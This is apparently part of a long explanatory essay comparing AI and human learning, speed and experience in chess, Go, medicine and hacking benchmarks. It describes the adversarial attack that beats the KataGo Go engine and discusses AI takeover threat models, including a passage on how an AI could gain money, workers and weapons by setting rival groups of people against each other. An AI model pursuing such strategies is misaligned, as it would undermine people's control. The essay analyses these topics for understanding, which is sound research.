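Going from one million attempts to ten million raises the square root from 5.26 to 5.68, a gain of less than half of σ. An approach with a better average or a wider spread could easily add more. As runs get longer in this model, the chance that a run ten times as long beats a shorter one falls towards a half, because the result depends almost entirely on which approach each run happened to choose. Liu and colleagues present this model as a hypothesis and haven't shown that it describes what happens inside the agents.

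People's improvement doesn't seem to slow in the same way. In programming contests that last 10 to 14 days, Liu and colleagues found that each later doubling of time brought the leading contestants a larger gain than the one before. In the one contest where they compared agents and people over the same period, the agents improved quickly and then levelled off, and the top ten people eventually overtook them. The comparison probably favours the humans, since the people who finish at the top are likely to be those who improved late. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a model running a hundred times faster than a person gets the equivalent of a hundred days of human thought from one day.

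### How much time makes up for a weaker model?

In Vernor Vinge's thought experiment, a dog's mind running at very high speed would never reach a human insight, however long it thought. Whether a weaker AI model could match a stronger one by thinking longer depends on how much weaker it is and whether it has a method that gives better results with more time.

In board games, thinking time is a good substitute for training. Jones varied how much his Hex networks trained and how far they searched, and found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search. A poorly trained network could therefore match a better-trained one by searching for longer. This trade-off ended once the better network was searching only a single position, because its search could not be reduced any further.

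Stockfish provides a second estimate of how much extra time makes up for a weaker method. Since version 12, it has used a small neural network to judge positions, and *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* compares this with the older hand-written method. In very deep searches, the older method had to examine 16 times as many positions to play equally well. It spent half as long on each position, so it needed about eight times as long overall. In searches of fewer than about 700 positions, the older method was just as good. The extra time a weaker method needs therefore also depends on how long both sides think.

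AISI estimated time horizons for language models like METR's, but for hacking tasks and at an 80 per cent success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best current models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. At the smaller budget, the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months as companies released better models. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so a budget twenty times as large lengthened the horizon roughly as much as 13 months of better models had.

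Time can plausibly close a gap of that size. In The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 gained about six steps when its budget rose tenfold. If another tenfold increase, to a billion tokens, added six more, it would match the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged only 1.7 steps on 10 million tokens. If each tenfold increase in its budget added one step, which is what the largest improvement AISI saw would amount to, it would need about a hundred million times the budget to reach the 9.8 steps that Opus 4.6 managed on 10 million tokens. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it suggests that no practical amount of time would be enough.

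The older model probably does worse than this calculation implies, because weaker models also gain less from each extra token. In another set of hacking tasks, AISI found that newer models kept improving when given many tokens, while older ones gained less. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models did better mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and only on some tests by using fewer tokens. A speed-up therefore helps a strong model more than a weak one. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of the rate of progress in hacking is about 60 per cent higher when each model can use 50 million tokens than when it can use 2.5 million.

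## What does a machine gain from replaying its own history and pooling its copies' experience?

A machine can learn more than a person from the same event, because its developers can train it on the record many times and copy the result into every instance. It gains most where it can practise on something close to the real task, such as a game or a copy of the software it will face. It gains much less where nobody has tried the action that matters, or where an opponent changes between encounters.

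"Replay" can mean three things. Developers can train a model again on stored experience, which changes its weights. They can also restore a saved state, such as a position in a game or a snapshot of a computer, and let the system try a different action from there. Or an agent can reread its own logs for information while it works, without changing its weights. A footballer who misses a penalty can go over it in her mind and watch it on film, but she can't return to the moment before the kick and aim for the other corner.

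### Training again on stored experience

Experience replay comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, such as points in a game. In a method called Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well from then on. Suppose it takes the action, receives a reward r and ends up in a new situation s′. It then corrects its estimate:

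Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new situation. The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets is the difference between the value calculated from the step's result and the previous estimate.

A system without replay makes this correction once and discards the step. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) credits Lin (1992) with the alternative of keeping each step in a memory and learning from it again later. The AI laboratory DeepMind used this idea in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) to train a neural network on video games. The program repeats four operations:

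1. It takes an action, usually the one with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.
2. It stores the situation, action, reward and next situation, overwriting the oldest record if the memory is full.
3. It draws a small batch of stored steps at random.
4. For each step in the batch, it adjusts the network's weights to bring Q(s, a) closer to r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

The random draws matter because successive moments in a game look almost the same, and training on a long run of similar examples can make a network unstable (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). DeepMind's better-known 2015 version, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), also used an older copy of the network to supply the estimates for s′. *Reconciling λ-Returns with Experience Replay* (2018) says this helps stop the estimates from oscillating.

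Even with replay, DQN learned slowly. DeepMind gave it about 38 days of play on each game and used each recorded step about eight times on average. The professional games tester whose scores DeepMind used for comparison had practised each game for about two hours.

A corridor of three rooms shows what replay adds. The system walks from room 1 through room 2 to room 3 and receives a reward of 1 when it leaves room 3. All its estimates start at 0, the learning rate α is 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

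| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one walk, updating in the order lived | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After two walks | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After three walks | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After one walk, replayed backwards | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first walk, the system updates rooms 1 and 2 before it has found the reward, so only the estimate for room 3 changes. Each further walk carries the value back by one room. Replaying the first walk backwards updates room 3, then room 2, then room 1, so one walk is enough to change all three estimates. In a corridor of a hundred rooms, the system would need a hundred walks without this replay and only one with it.

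DQN draws its records at random rather than backwards. To carry the value to room 1, it has to draw rooms 3, 2 and 1 in that order, though other draws can come in between. Each of the three takes three draws on average, so DQN needs about nine updates, while the system that learns only as it walks needs seven. Random replay therefore saves two walks but no computation. That is worthwhile for a machine with fast chips if each walk is slow, expensive or dangerous. *Prioritized Experience Replay* makes replay more efficient by drawing the most surprising steps more often. In the corridor, always picking the step with the largest gap would update the rooms in backward order and take only three updates.

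The corridor does flatter replay, because the three-walk delay comes from a rule that looks only one step ahead. *Reconciling λ-Returns with Experience Replay* gives a more general target:

R_t = r_t + γ[λR_{t+1} + (1 − λ) max Q(s_{t+1}, a′)]

Setting λ to 0 gives the Q-learning target. Setting it to 1 adds up the rewards that actually followed, so a system that waits until the end of its first walk can then give room 1 its value of 0.81. It has to remember that walk but does not need a large store of old ones.

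### Going back to a saved state

Restoring a saved state lets a system find out what a different action would have done. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, give this as one reason for the success of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. A program can try a move, see what follows, then return to exactly the same position and try another. Any difference in the results comes from the moves or from chance afterwards, and repeating the trials averages out the chance.

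Suppose a burglar has to pass through twenty pairs of doors, and one door in each pair sets off an alarm. The chance of getting through on the first attempt by guessing is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. A burglar who could return to the moment before each mistake would always get through, after opening about ten wrong doors on average. After one such rehearsal, the burglar could walk straight to the vault in the real building, provided that its doors matched those in the rehearsal.

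Software often comes close to meeting that condition. An attacker who has the same program as the victim can crash it thousands of times on a private machine, and the victim sees nothing until the attack that works. This rehearsal helps less if the victim has configured the program differently or has someone watching the network. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two reinforcement-learning researchers make this point more broadly. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations.

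### Thousands of years of practice

The largest stores of machine experience used to come from self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. The program always has an opponent of about its own strength, and the rules determine who won, so it can produce as many game records as its hardware allows. Three programs from 2017 to 2019 made this approach famous.

| Program | Game | Practice | Result |
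|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) | Go | 4.9 million games in three days, or about 560 years at an hour a game | Won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol |
| AlphaStar (DeepMind, January 2019) | StarCraft II | Up to 200 years for each agent, in 14 days | Beat two professionals 5–0 each |
| OpenAI Five (OpenAI, April 2019) | Dota 2 | About 45,000 years in ten months | Beat the reigning world champions 2–0 |

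OpenAI Five needed far more experience than a person does to reach the same level at Dota 2. Someone who plays eight hours a day for twenty years gets about 6.7 years of actual play. OpenAI Five had nearly 7,000 times as much, mostly because OpenAI ran a huge number of games at once. It became better than the best human team, but only at a version of the game with 17 of its more than 100 characters. A professional could have switched to the full game the next day, while OpenAI Five would have needed more training.

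### Agents that learn from their own logs

Language models start with broad knowledge from their training text, so an agent built on one may need only a few notes from its own work to improve. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged but gave them a memory for saving useful methods from one problem to the next. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Without the memory, GPT-4o solved about 10 per cent of the puzzles. With it, the model worked out that a short program could find the answers, saved the program and solved 99 per cent.

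That gain came from one trick that worked on every later puzzle. Notes from a negotiation with one company would probably help less in a negotiation with another. Rereading notes also takes time and computation whenever the agent needs the lesson again, while training builds the lesson into the weights.

A network trained on new experience can lose old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Replaying old records alongside the new ones reduces it. Sutton and Javed, who founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" on an investment firm's podcast. They were discussing their own company's goal, so the remark is better evidence of where research is heading than of a cure.

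### Pooling what the copies learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023) that digital minds have a huge advantage over people because they can pool their experience. A person's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of their brain, so it dies with them unless someone else learns it through slow and painful education. Copies of a model have identical weights, so thousands of them can study different data and merge what they learned by averaging.

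He repeated the argument on the Big Technology Podcast in June 2026. In the extract in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he describes copies that each work out how they would like to change their weights, then all adopt the average of those changes. If K copies start with the same weights w, and copy k's data suggest a change g_k, then every copy moves to

w + (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_K)/K

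If K copies each study an equal amount of data and work out one small change from it, the average of their changes is the change one copy would have made after studying all the data. The copies therefore learn in one step what would take a single copy K times as long. Developers already train large models this way, spreading the data over thousands of chips.

Hinton said on the podcast that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits. Clear speech carries about 13 bits a second, so a person would have to talk nonstop for about 2,400 years to convey as much. A summary of one of his lectures on the website Stellar Moments uses smaller numbers, a billion bits for the copies and 100 for a spoken sentence, which is a ratio of ten million. In a clip from another lecture, included in the University of Manitoba's *Are we designing AI to serve us—or replace us?* (2026), he called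 AI systems "millions of times better than us" at sharing what they learn.

These figures describe the size of the message, which can be far larger than what a copy has learned. Suppose a copy reads a million tokens. At one bit per character, that text contains about 3.75 million bits, which is the most the copy can learn about the world from it. The copy would send a trillion bits of changes to its weights, more than 250,000 times as much. It could have sent the text instead, but averaging saves the other copies the work of studying it. People can't skip that work, so a trainee can read everything a great surgeon wrote and still need years of practice.

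Pooling helps most with rare events. An agent that makes 100 attempts a day will see a one-in-10,000 event about once every 100 days. A thousand such agents that pool their records will see it about ten times a day. Hinton's comparison of two doctors, one of whom has seen vastly more patients, relies on the same effect. The gain is smaller for common events. The error in an estimated success rate shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so 10,000 times as much experience makes the estimate only 100 times as precise.

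In OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a South Korean critic objects that Hinton's description is misleading about today's chatbots. Chatbots do most of their learning before release, and the copies that talk to users keep fixed weights. When a chatbot seems to learn during a conversation, it is only referring back to stored text. The critic also asks what should happen if one copy's experience calls for raising a weight and another's calls for lowering it.

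Companies usually keep a model's weights fixed while it is in use, so a lesson one copy learns this morning won't normally be in the others' weights this afternoon. But a company can still pool the copies' experience by collecting their records and training the next version on them, which delays the sharing by weeks or months. Agents that use a common set of notes can share a discovery within seconds.

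Conflicting changes are normal in training, and averaging produces a compromise between them, but the compromise can fail if copies learn separately for too long. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and its task is to return the input unchanged. One copy might learn weights of 1 and 1, and another −1 and −1. Both work, but their average is 0 and 0, which turns every input into 0. Copies are much less likely to drift so far apart if they start from the same weights and merge often.

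### Half a million years of reading

Barak and Edelman compare a model's training with a working life. They suppose that an average worker reads or hears about 10 pages a day, or roughly 2 million tokens a year, and that a future AI system trains on a trillion tokens. They equate this with 5 million years of a worker's reading, but the division gives a tenth of that:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 500,000 years

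Training sets have since outgrown their example. Alibaba said it trained Qwen3, a family of models released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which would take the same worker 18 million years. The figure depends heavily on the worker's assumed pace. Someone who read at 340 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through about 79 million tokens a year and finish in about 450,000 years.

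People learn from more than text. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* discusses the argument that a lifetime of sight, sound and touch contains as much raw data as a language model's training set, and finds it unconvincing. Zheng and Meister's kittens are one reason to agree. They could have learned only about two bits from growing up among vertical stripes, so a vast amount of raw sensory data may contain very little that is new. If so, comparing how much people and models read also shows how inefficiently models learn. Barak and Edelman's worker knows how to do a job after taking in about 40 million tokens over twenty years, roughly a millionth of Qwen3's training set.

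In an essay about whether better information processing wins long contests of strategy, Barak and Edelman use the comparison to argue in passing that a model's basic abilities will mostly be fixed by the time it starts work, because anything it reads on the job will be tiny next to its training data. The argument is sound for one agent working alone but weaker for a fleet. If Anthropic's 30,000 research agents wrote at the rate of the agents in the Bun port, they would produce a trillion tokens in about five weeks. Much of that text would be repetitive, but some of it would record which attempts passed a test and which failed, and a developer can use that kind of record to train the next model.

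### What the records leave out

A record shows what followed the action that someone took, and says nothing directly about the alternatives. Suppose a negotiator has notes on 10,000 negotiations and made the first offer in 9,900 of them. An AI system that wants to know whether it should always wait for the other side to make an offer can use only the remaining 100. Statisticians handle this by giving each record a weight of

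π(a)/μ(a)

where μ(a) is how often the old policy took the action and π(a) is how often the new one would. Here the weight is 1/0.01, or 100, for the negotiations in which she waited and zero for the rest. If she had never waited, the calculation would require dividing by zero, and no quantity of notes would help. Even the 100 could mislead if she waited only when she knew that the other side was desperate to agree.

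Q-learning can make this problem worse. Its update uses the highest estimate among the available actions, and an untried action may have the highest estimate only because the network's estimate is too high. A system that can act will try the action, get less reward than estimated, and correct the error, but a system that has only old records will keep the error and spread it to earlier steps, just as the reward spread back through the corridor. Records also become outdated as the system improves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that very old steps may come from a policy very different from the current one, and that learning from them is not guaranteed to be harmless.

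Human opponents are a further difficulty because nobody can reset them. A company that catches an intruder changes its passwords, so the intruder's record of the first attempt goes out of date. In an interview with *The Guardian*, reported in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*, Hinton says that people would also have no way to "rerun the game" if an AI system took over. An AI system that tried and failed would probably have a harder second attempt, since people would know what to look for.

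### How simple tricks beat expert Go programs

KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, learned from millions of games against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained another program solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program does not play Go well, but it gets KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo usually fails to detect the danger until it is too late to escape.

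More thinking time did not remove the weakness, as the attack could still win when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. KataGo probably never learned to judge such rings properly because strong players rarely build them, so few appeared in its self-play. Its Elo rating measured its results against opponents who played normally.

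The attacking program gained experience that KataGo lacked by training against a fixed copy of it. The copy never learned from its defeats, so the program could try one odd strategy after another until something worked. Anyone who obtains a copy of an AI system can practise against it in this way, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others. An AI system can't get the same practice against a particular person. It could rehearse on a simulation of that person or learn from conversations with thousands of others, but the target might behave differently.

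KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A newly trained attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version. The developers then added positions from that attack too. Another new attacker, which used a larger ring, still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. These win rates were lower than the original attack's, so the extra training probably left attackers fewer ways to win. The researchers also tried a different type of neural network, and newly trained attackers beat that too. The new attacks used various shapes inside the ring, and a human player could easily have dealt with all of them.

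## How does the gap between AI and people compare with gaps between people?

In PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, Geoffrey Hinton compares a doctor who has seen a few thousand patients with one who has seen a few hundred million. He says the more experienced doctor will have met many people with the same rare disease as you. That doctor has about 100,000 times the experience of the other. The gap between human doctors is usually much smaller. A family doctor who sees 30 patients a day for forty years holds about 300,000 consultations, which is only 300 times as many as a colleague who started seven weeks ago.

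A huge lead in experience does not necessarily produce a huge lead in skill. In diagnosis trials, AI models beat doctors by a modest margin. But in chess, the best programs win more often than they lose against masters, even when they start without a rook.

### The two doctors on trial

Hinton's example is most convincing for rare diseases. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a doctor who has seen a thousand patients has about a 1 per cent chance of having seen a case, while a doctor who has seen a hundred million patients will have seen about a thousand cases. But doctors also learn from textbooks and journals, which pool the cases of many other doctors. Today's language models learned most of their medicine from the same kinds of text, not from treating a hundred million patients. Trials therefore compare people who have examined patients with a system that hasn't but has read far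 more.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, describes in detail one such trial, run by Goh and colleagues. They gave 50 doctors complex written cases and randomly assigned them to use either their usual digital resources or those plus GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Raters scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which 70 clinicians collaborated more closely with an AI model. The clinician and the model each gave an independent opinion, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed.

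| Trial | Doctors with usual resources | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* (average accuracy) | 75% | 85% if the model went first, 82% if the clinician did | 90% |

The models alone scored about 15 points more than doctors with their usual resources, although the margin of error in Goh's trial put the difference anywhere from 2 to 30 points. A perfect score would have been only about 25 points above those doctors' score. Because no one can score higher than that, a test like this can't show whether a model is slightly better than a good doctor or thousands of times more experienced.

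The doctors in Goh's trial gained almost nothing from having access to a model that diagnosed better than they did. Goh and colleagues suggest that some may have asked the model poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that went against their first impression, but they did not test this. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found that models made doctors more accurate but also led them to trust advice they should have rejected.

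*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) compared an AI system called CaBot with leading experts. Five physicians read pairs of explanations for 31 difficult cases, one by CaBot and one by the expert who had discussed the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They identified the source correctly 26 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, so they usually mistook each for the other. On a subset of 22 cases, they also rated CaBot higher for the quality of its diagnoses, reasons and citations, and for how engaging it was. These ratings measure how good the explanations seemed to other doctors, which is not quite the same as how often they were right.

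*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* had 28 doctors, seven at each of four levels of experience, diagnose five cases of rare blood disease. Working alone, the blood specialists did significantly better than the other doctors. Once everyone had seen a model's list of possible diagnoses, the levels no longer differed significantly. On these cases, the list seems to have helped the other doctors about as much as specialist training would have, though with so few doctors and cases the study could easily have missed a remaining difference.

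Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. In the trial in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), all 50 cases came from patients with confirmed rare diseases, and each write-up stopped just before the diagnosis or the test that settled it. By then, somebody had asked the patient the right questions and decided which answers to write down. A doctor in a clinic has to do that for every patient with a cough, and almost none of them have a rare disease.

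Hinton himself once overestimated the value of experience. In 2016 he said there was no need to train new radiologists, because AI with its broader experience would outperform them within five years. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he later admitted that he had thought too narrowly about image analysis and misjudged the pace of change, though he still believes he was right about the direction. Having seen more scans than any radiologist helps an AI read scans, but radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs and discuss the results with other doctors.

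### What experience gives an expert

In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while choosing a move. World-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts, but they noticed the promising ones much sooner. According to Fernand Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, de Groot concluded that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Having 180 times as long did not make up for what the amateur hadn't learned.

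William Chase and Herbert Simon explained this in 1973 with a theory of stored patterns. They showed players a position for a few seconds and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters rebuilt positions from real games almost perfectly, but they lost most of their advantage when the pieces were scattered at random. A later review by Gobet and Simon, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Expertise vs Randomness* (2007), found that strong players keep a small advantage even with random positions. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", where a beginner sees two dozen separate pieces. According to *Expert Chess Memory*, each chunk also brings possible moves to mind, so a master can find a good move without looking far ahead.

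Gobet built this idea into a computer model of a chess player and gave it 150,000 chunks to approximate a grandmaster. A person would have to learn about 41 chunks a day to reach that number in ten years. Bilalic (2010) argues that novices' basic abilities are no weaker than experts', but that novices have less of the specific knowledge that guides what they notice.

Stored patterns explain only part of the difference, though. When Gobet and Campitelli gave players more complicated positions, the stronger ones looked further ahead and searched faster. The strongest sometimes searched ten times as much as players in earlier studies had.

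In 2014, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald pooled dozens of studies to estimate how much of the variation in performance between people was associated with deliberate practice. The share was about a quarter in games, about a fifth in music and sport, and very small in education and the professions. The figure for games corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. If hours of practice and skill both follow a bell curve, someone who practises more than 84 per cent of players would on average be better than about 69 per cent of them.

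Anders Ericsson, the psychologist who developed the idea of deliberate practice, objected that the analysis counted the wrong activities. He defined deliberate practice as exercises that target a particular weakness, usually set by a teacher, with feedback on every attempt. Simply doing a job for longer does not qualify. Cognitive Science Summaries (2000) describes an earlier paper in which he and Neil Charness argued that common sense would never settle whether talent or training matters more, and that researchers would have to study in detail what developing experts do.

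If Ericsson is right, the number of patients is a poor measure of either doctor's experience. A doctor who sends patients home and never hears what became of them learns little from each one, and an AI system trained on a hundred million records with the same gaps might mostly learn to repeat the doctors' mistakes. But the meta-analysis compares people whose practice might differ tenfold, so it doesn't show that 100,000 times as much experience would be useless.

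### Kasparov against whole teams

If chess experts rely mainly on patterns, they should still play well when they have little time to think. Gobet and Simon tested this in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* with results from matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played an entire national team at once. He had to divide his time among four to eight strong opponents, many of them grandmasters, but played only slightly worse than in ordinary tournaments.

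With four later matches included, Gobet gives Kasparov's median performance as 2,682 Elo. Kasparov's tournament rating was mostly around 2,750 to 2,800 in those years, so he lost roughly 70 to 120 points. A loss of 100 points means he would be expected to score 36 per cent against himself at full strength. If he typically had a sixth of the usual time, a 100-point loss works out to about 40 points for each halving of his time, while chess programmers expect an engine to lose 70.

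Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst criticised the study in 2003 for not reporting how much Kasparov's results varied. The middle half of his performances covered about 200 points, around twice the loss that Gobet and Simon were trying to measure. Chabris and Hearst also used a computer to find blunders in games that the same leading grandmasters had played at different speeds. The players made 5.02 blunders per thousand moves when they had about three minutes a move, and 6.85 when they had less than thirty seconds. For someone who plays 40 moves a game, that is about one blunder every five games at the slow speed and one every three and a half at the fast speed.

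Chabris and Hearst considered this a substantial drop and a sign that looking ahead matters more than Chase and Simon had thought. Gobet replied that a 36.5 per cent increase in blunders is small for players whose time was cut by more than five-sixths. But a count of blunders catches only gross mistakes, and Gobet himself says that top players lose more games through a build-up of small errors. Hurrying probably harmed their play more than the count suggests.

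### From novice to engine on one scale

The Elo formula puts these gaps on a common scale. The ratings below are rounded, and the novice's is a guess for someone who has recently learned the rules. The champion's rating is Magnus Carlsen's peak, the highest any person has reached.

| Player | Rating | Gap to the player above | Expected score against the player above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading engine | 3,600 | | |
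| Champion | 2,880 | 720 | 1.6% |
| Master | 2,300 | 580 | 3.4% |
| Novice | 800 | 1,500 | 0.02% |

On these figures, the gap between the engine and the champion is larger than the gap between the champion and the master, but only about half the gap between the master and the novice. The champion could expect to draw with the engine about once every thirty games. The novice would need about 5,600 games to expect one point against the master.

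The engine's rating is the least certain. It comes from games between engines, which rarely play people on equal terms, so nobody knows whether 720 points on that part of the scale mean the same as 720 points between two people. Ratings also can't show whether a stronger player could win with fewer pieces, which is closer to the situation of a clever AI system with little money or equipment.

### Playing without a rook

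An old way to measure a gap in chess skill is the odds game, in which the stronger player starts without some of their pieces. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, have set up versions of it to play odds games against people. By December 2025, these versions had played over a million games.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the most careful test in slow games. In 31 games, Leela started without a rook against players with an average rating of 2,166. Each person had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The organisers offered prize money for wins and draws and guarded against cheating. Leela played quickly, on a home computer, and faced up to a dozen opponents at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

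An extra rook should decide a game between two masters, so Leela had to recover from a losing position in most of these games. It made positions so complicated that its opponents eventually missed something. The people who won played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as rated by a strong engine, while some who scored 90 to 92 per cent lost. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who ran Leela, estimates that at this speed it would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2,400 when it gives up a rook, and about 2,600 when it gives up a knight.

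Leela could give up more in fast games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over 30 games. Each side had about three minutes a game, plus an extra second per move in most games. Several grandmasters tried and failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose fast-game rating is over 2,700, won 20–14, though he was behind after his first day. The next best player in the slower games lost 32–25. Kaufman expects Leela's results to fall noticeably with every minute added to the clock.

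In fast games without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela had a performance rating of 2,909, compared with 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Kaufman concludes that people play about 600 points better with the longer time. Over 60 moves, the slow games allow two hours and the fast ones five minutes, so 24 times as much time adds about 600 points, or about 130 per doubling. Kasparov lost far less per halving, probably because he still had enough time per move to check his ideas. The people in the slow games were much weaker players, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that extra time recovers a good part of a skill gap when people start with very little time.

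Developers have also adapted Leela to play against people who make mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in odds games, keeping up the tension matters more than playing the best moves, and that Leela often worsens its own position to create chances. The same gambles would probably fail against another strong engine, which would make few mistakes. Skill can also make up for only some of the missing pieces. If Leela started with only a king, it could never win, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

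### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he had taken the capital of the Aztec Empire. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses both conquests, along with Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of several key Indian Ocean ports for Portugal at about the same time. He argues that a modest lead in technology and strategy was enough to win, and he calls simplistic the model in which one party must become more powerful than the rest of the world combined before it can take over by force.

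The lead came partly from experience. Cortés had spent years in Spain's Caribbean colonies, and he took the Aztec emperor Moctezuma hostage. Pizarro did the same to the Inca emperor Atahualpa eleven years after Cortés's victory, and the Incas had no record of that conquest to learn from. Kokotajlo's *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a list of what he expected to find when he read further, ranks steel armour as the most important technology in Cortés's conquest, ahead of horses, steel weapons and guns. He gave himself only a 20 per cent chance of having the order right.

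Since the 1960s, historians have put much more weight on disease in explaining the Spanish conquests. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor within months. An epidemic probably also killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, whose sons then fought a civil war that ended just as Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help Albuquerque in Asia, so Europeans could win without it. That shows disease wasn't necessary everywhere, but not that Cortés or Pizarro could have won without it.

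Local allies are a more serious problem for the comparison. Kokotajlo himself has put them at 98 per cent of Cortés's army, or 49 local soldiers for every Spaniard. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for generations and had its own reasons to want them beaten. From the Tlaxcalan side, the war looks more like a regional uprising with some useful foreign help than a conquest by 500 strangers. Much of the written record comes from the Spaniards, who, as Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, presented their conquest as a just war. They also had good reason to exaggerate their part in it.

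The famous conquests, such as those of Cortés and Pizarro, succeeded, so estimating the value of a technological lead from them alone leaves out the expeditions that failed. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with armour, horses and about 300 men, only four of whom got back to Spanish territory.

Even so, Spain's alliances support part of Kokotajlo's argument. A small group doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined if it can turn some of them against the others, and the Tlaxcalans did not foresee that Spain would end up ruling them too. An AI system could gain money, workers and weapons in the same way, by offering some people an advantage over their rivals. Its success would depend heavily on how divided people were, and much less on how much faster it could think.

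### Which human gaps are similar?

In chess, the gap between AI and people is most like the one between a master and a weaker player who hasn't learned the patterns. The weaker player can't close it by concentrating harder, and even a large head start may not be enough. In medical diagnosis, it is most like the gap between a specialist and a doctor from another field. That gap matters a great deal to a patient with a rare disease, but the other doctor can narrow it by asking the specialist, which is easier than it was for the Aztecs to get Spanish armour and horses. The doctors in the blood-disease study likewise narrowed their gap with the model by reading its suggestions.

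A human expert's skill is also more consistent than a machine's. A Go professional would not keep falling for the encircling trick that beats KataGo, and a much weaker player can rarely beat a chess grandmaster by finding one such weakness.

Differences between people are least useful for judging the effect of doing many things at once. When Kasparov played several opponents simultaneously, he had to divide his attention among the boards, whereas an AI could run a separate copy of itself for each board.

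## When does acting first decide the outcome?

Acting first decides the outcome when two sides want the same thing, only one can have it, and the loser can't take it from the winner afterward. A tiny lead in speed is then as good as a huge one. Thousands of these contests take place on stock exchanges every day, and the exchanges' records show how small the winning lead can be.

### Races won by millionths of a second

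Suppose American share prices suddenly rise, and a trader in London has an offer open to sell a related share at the old price. The offer is now too cheap, so other traders rush to accept it while its owner rushes to cancel it. The exchange's computer handles messages about each share one at a time, so the first message to get through succeeds, and the exchange tells the other traders that they were too late.

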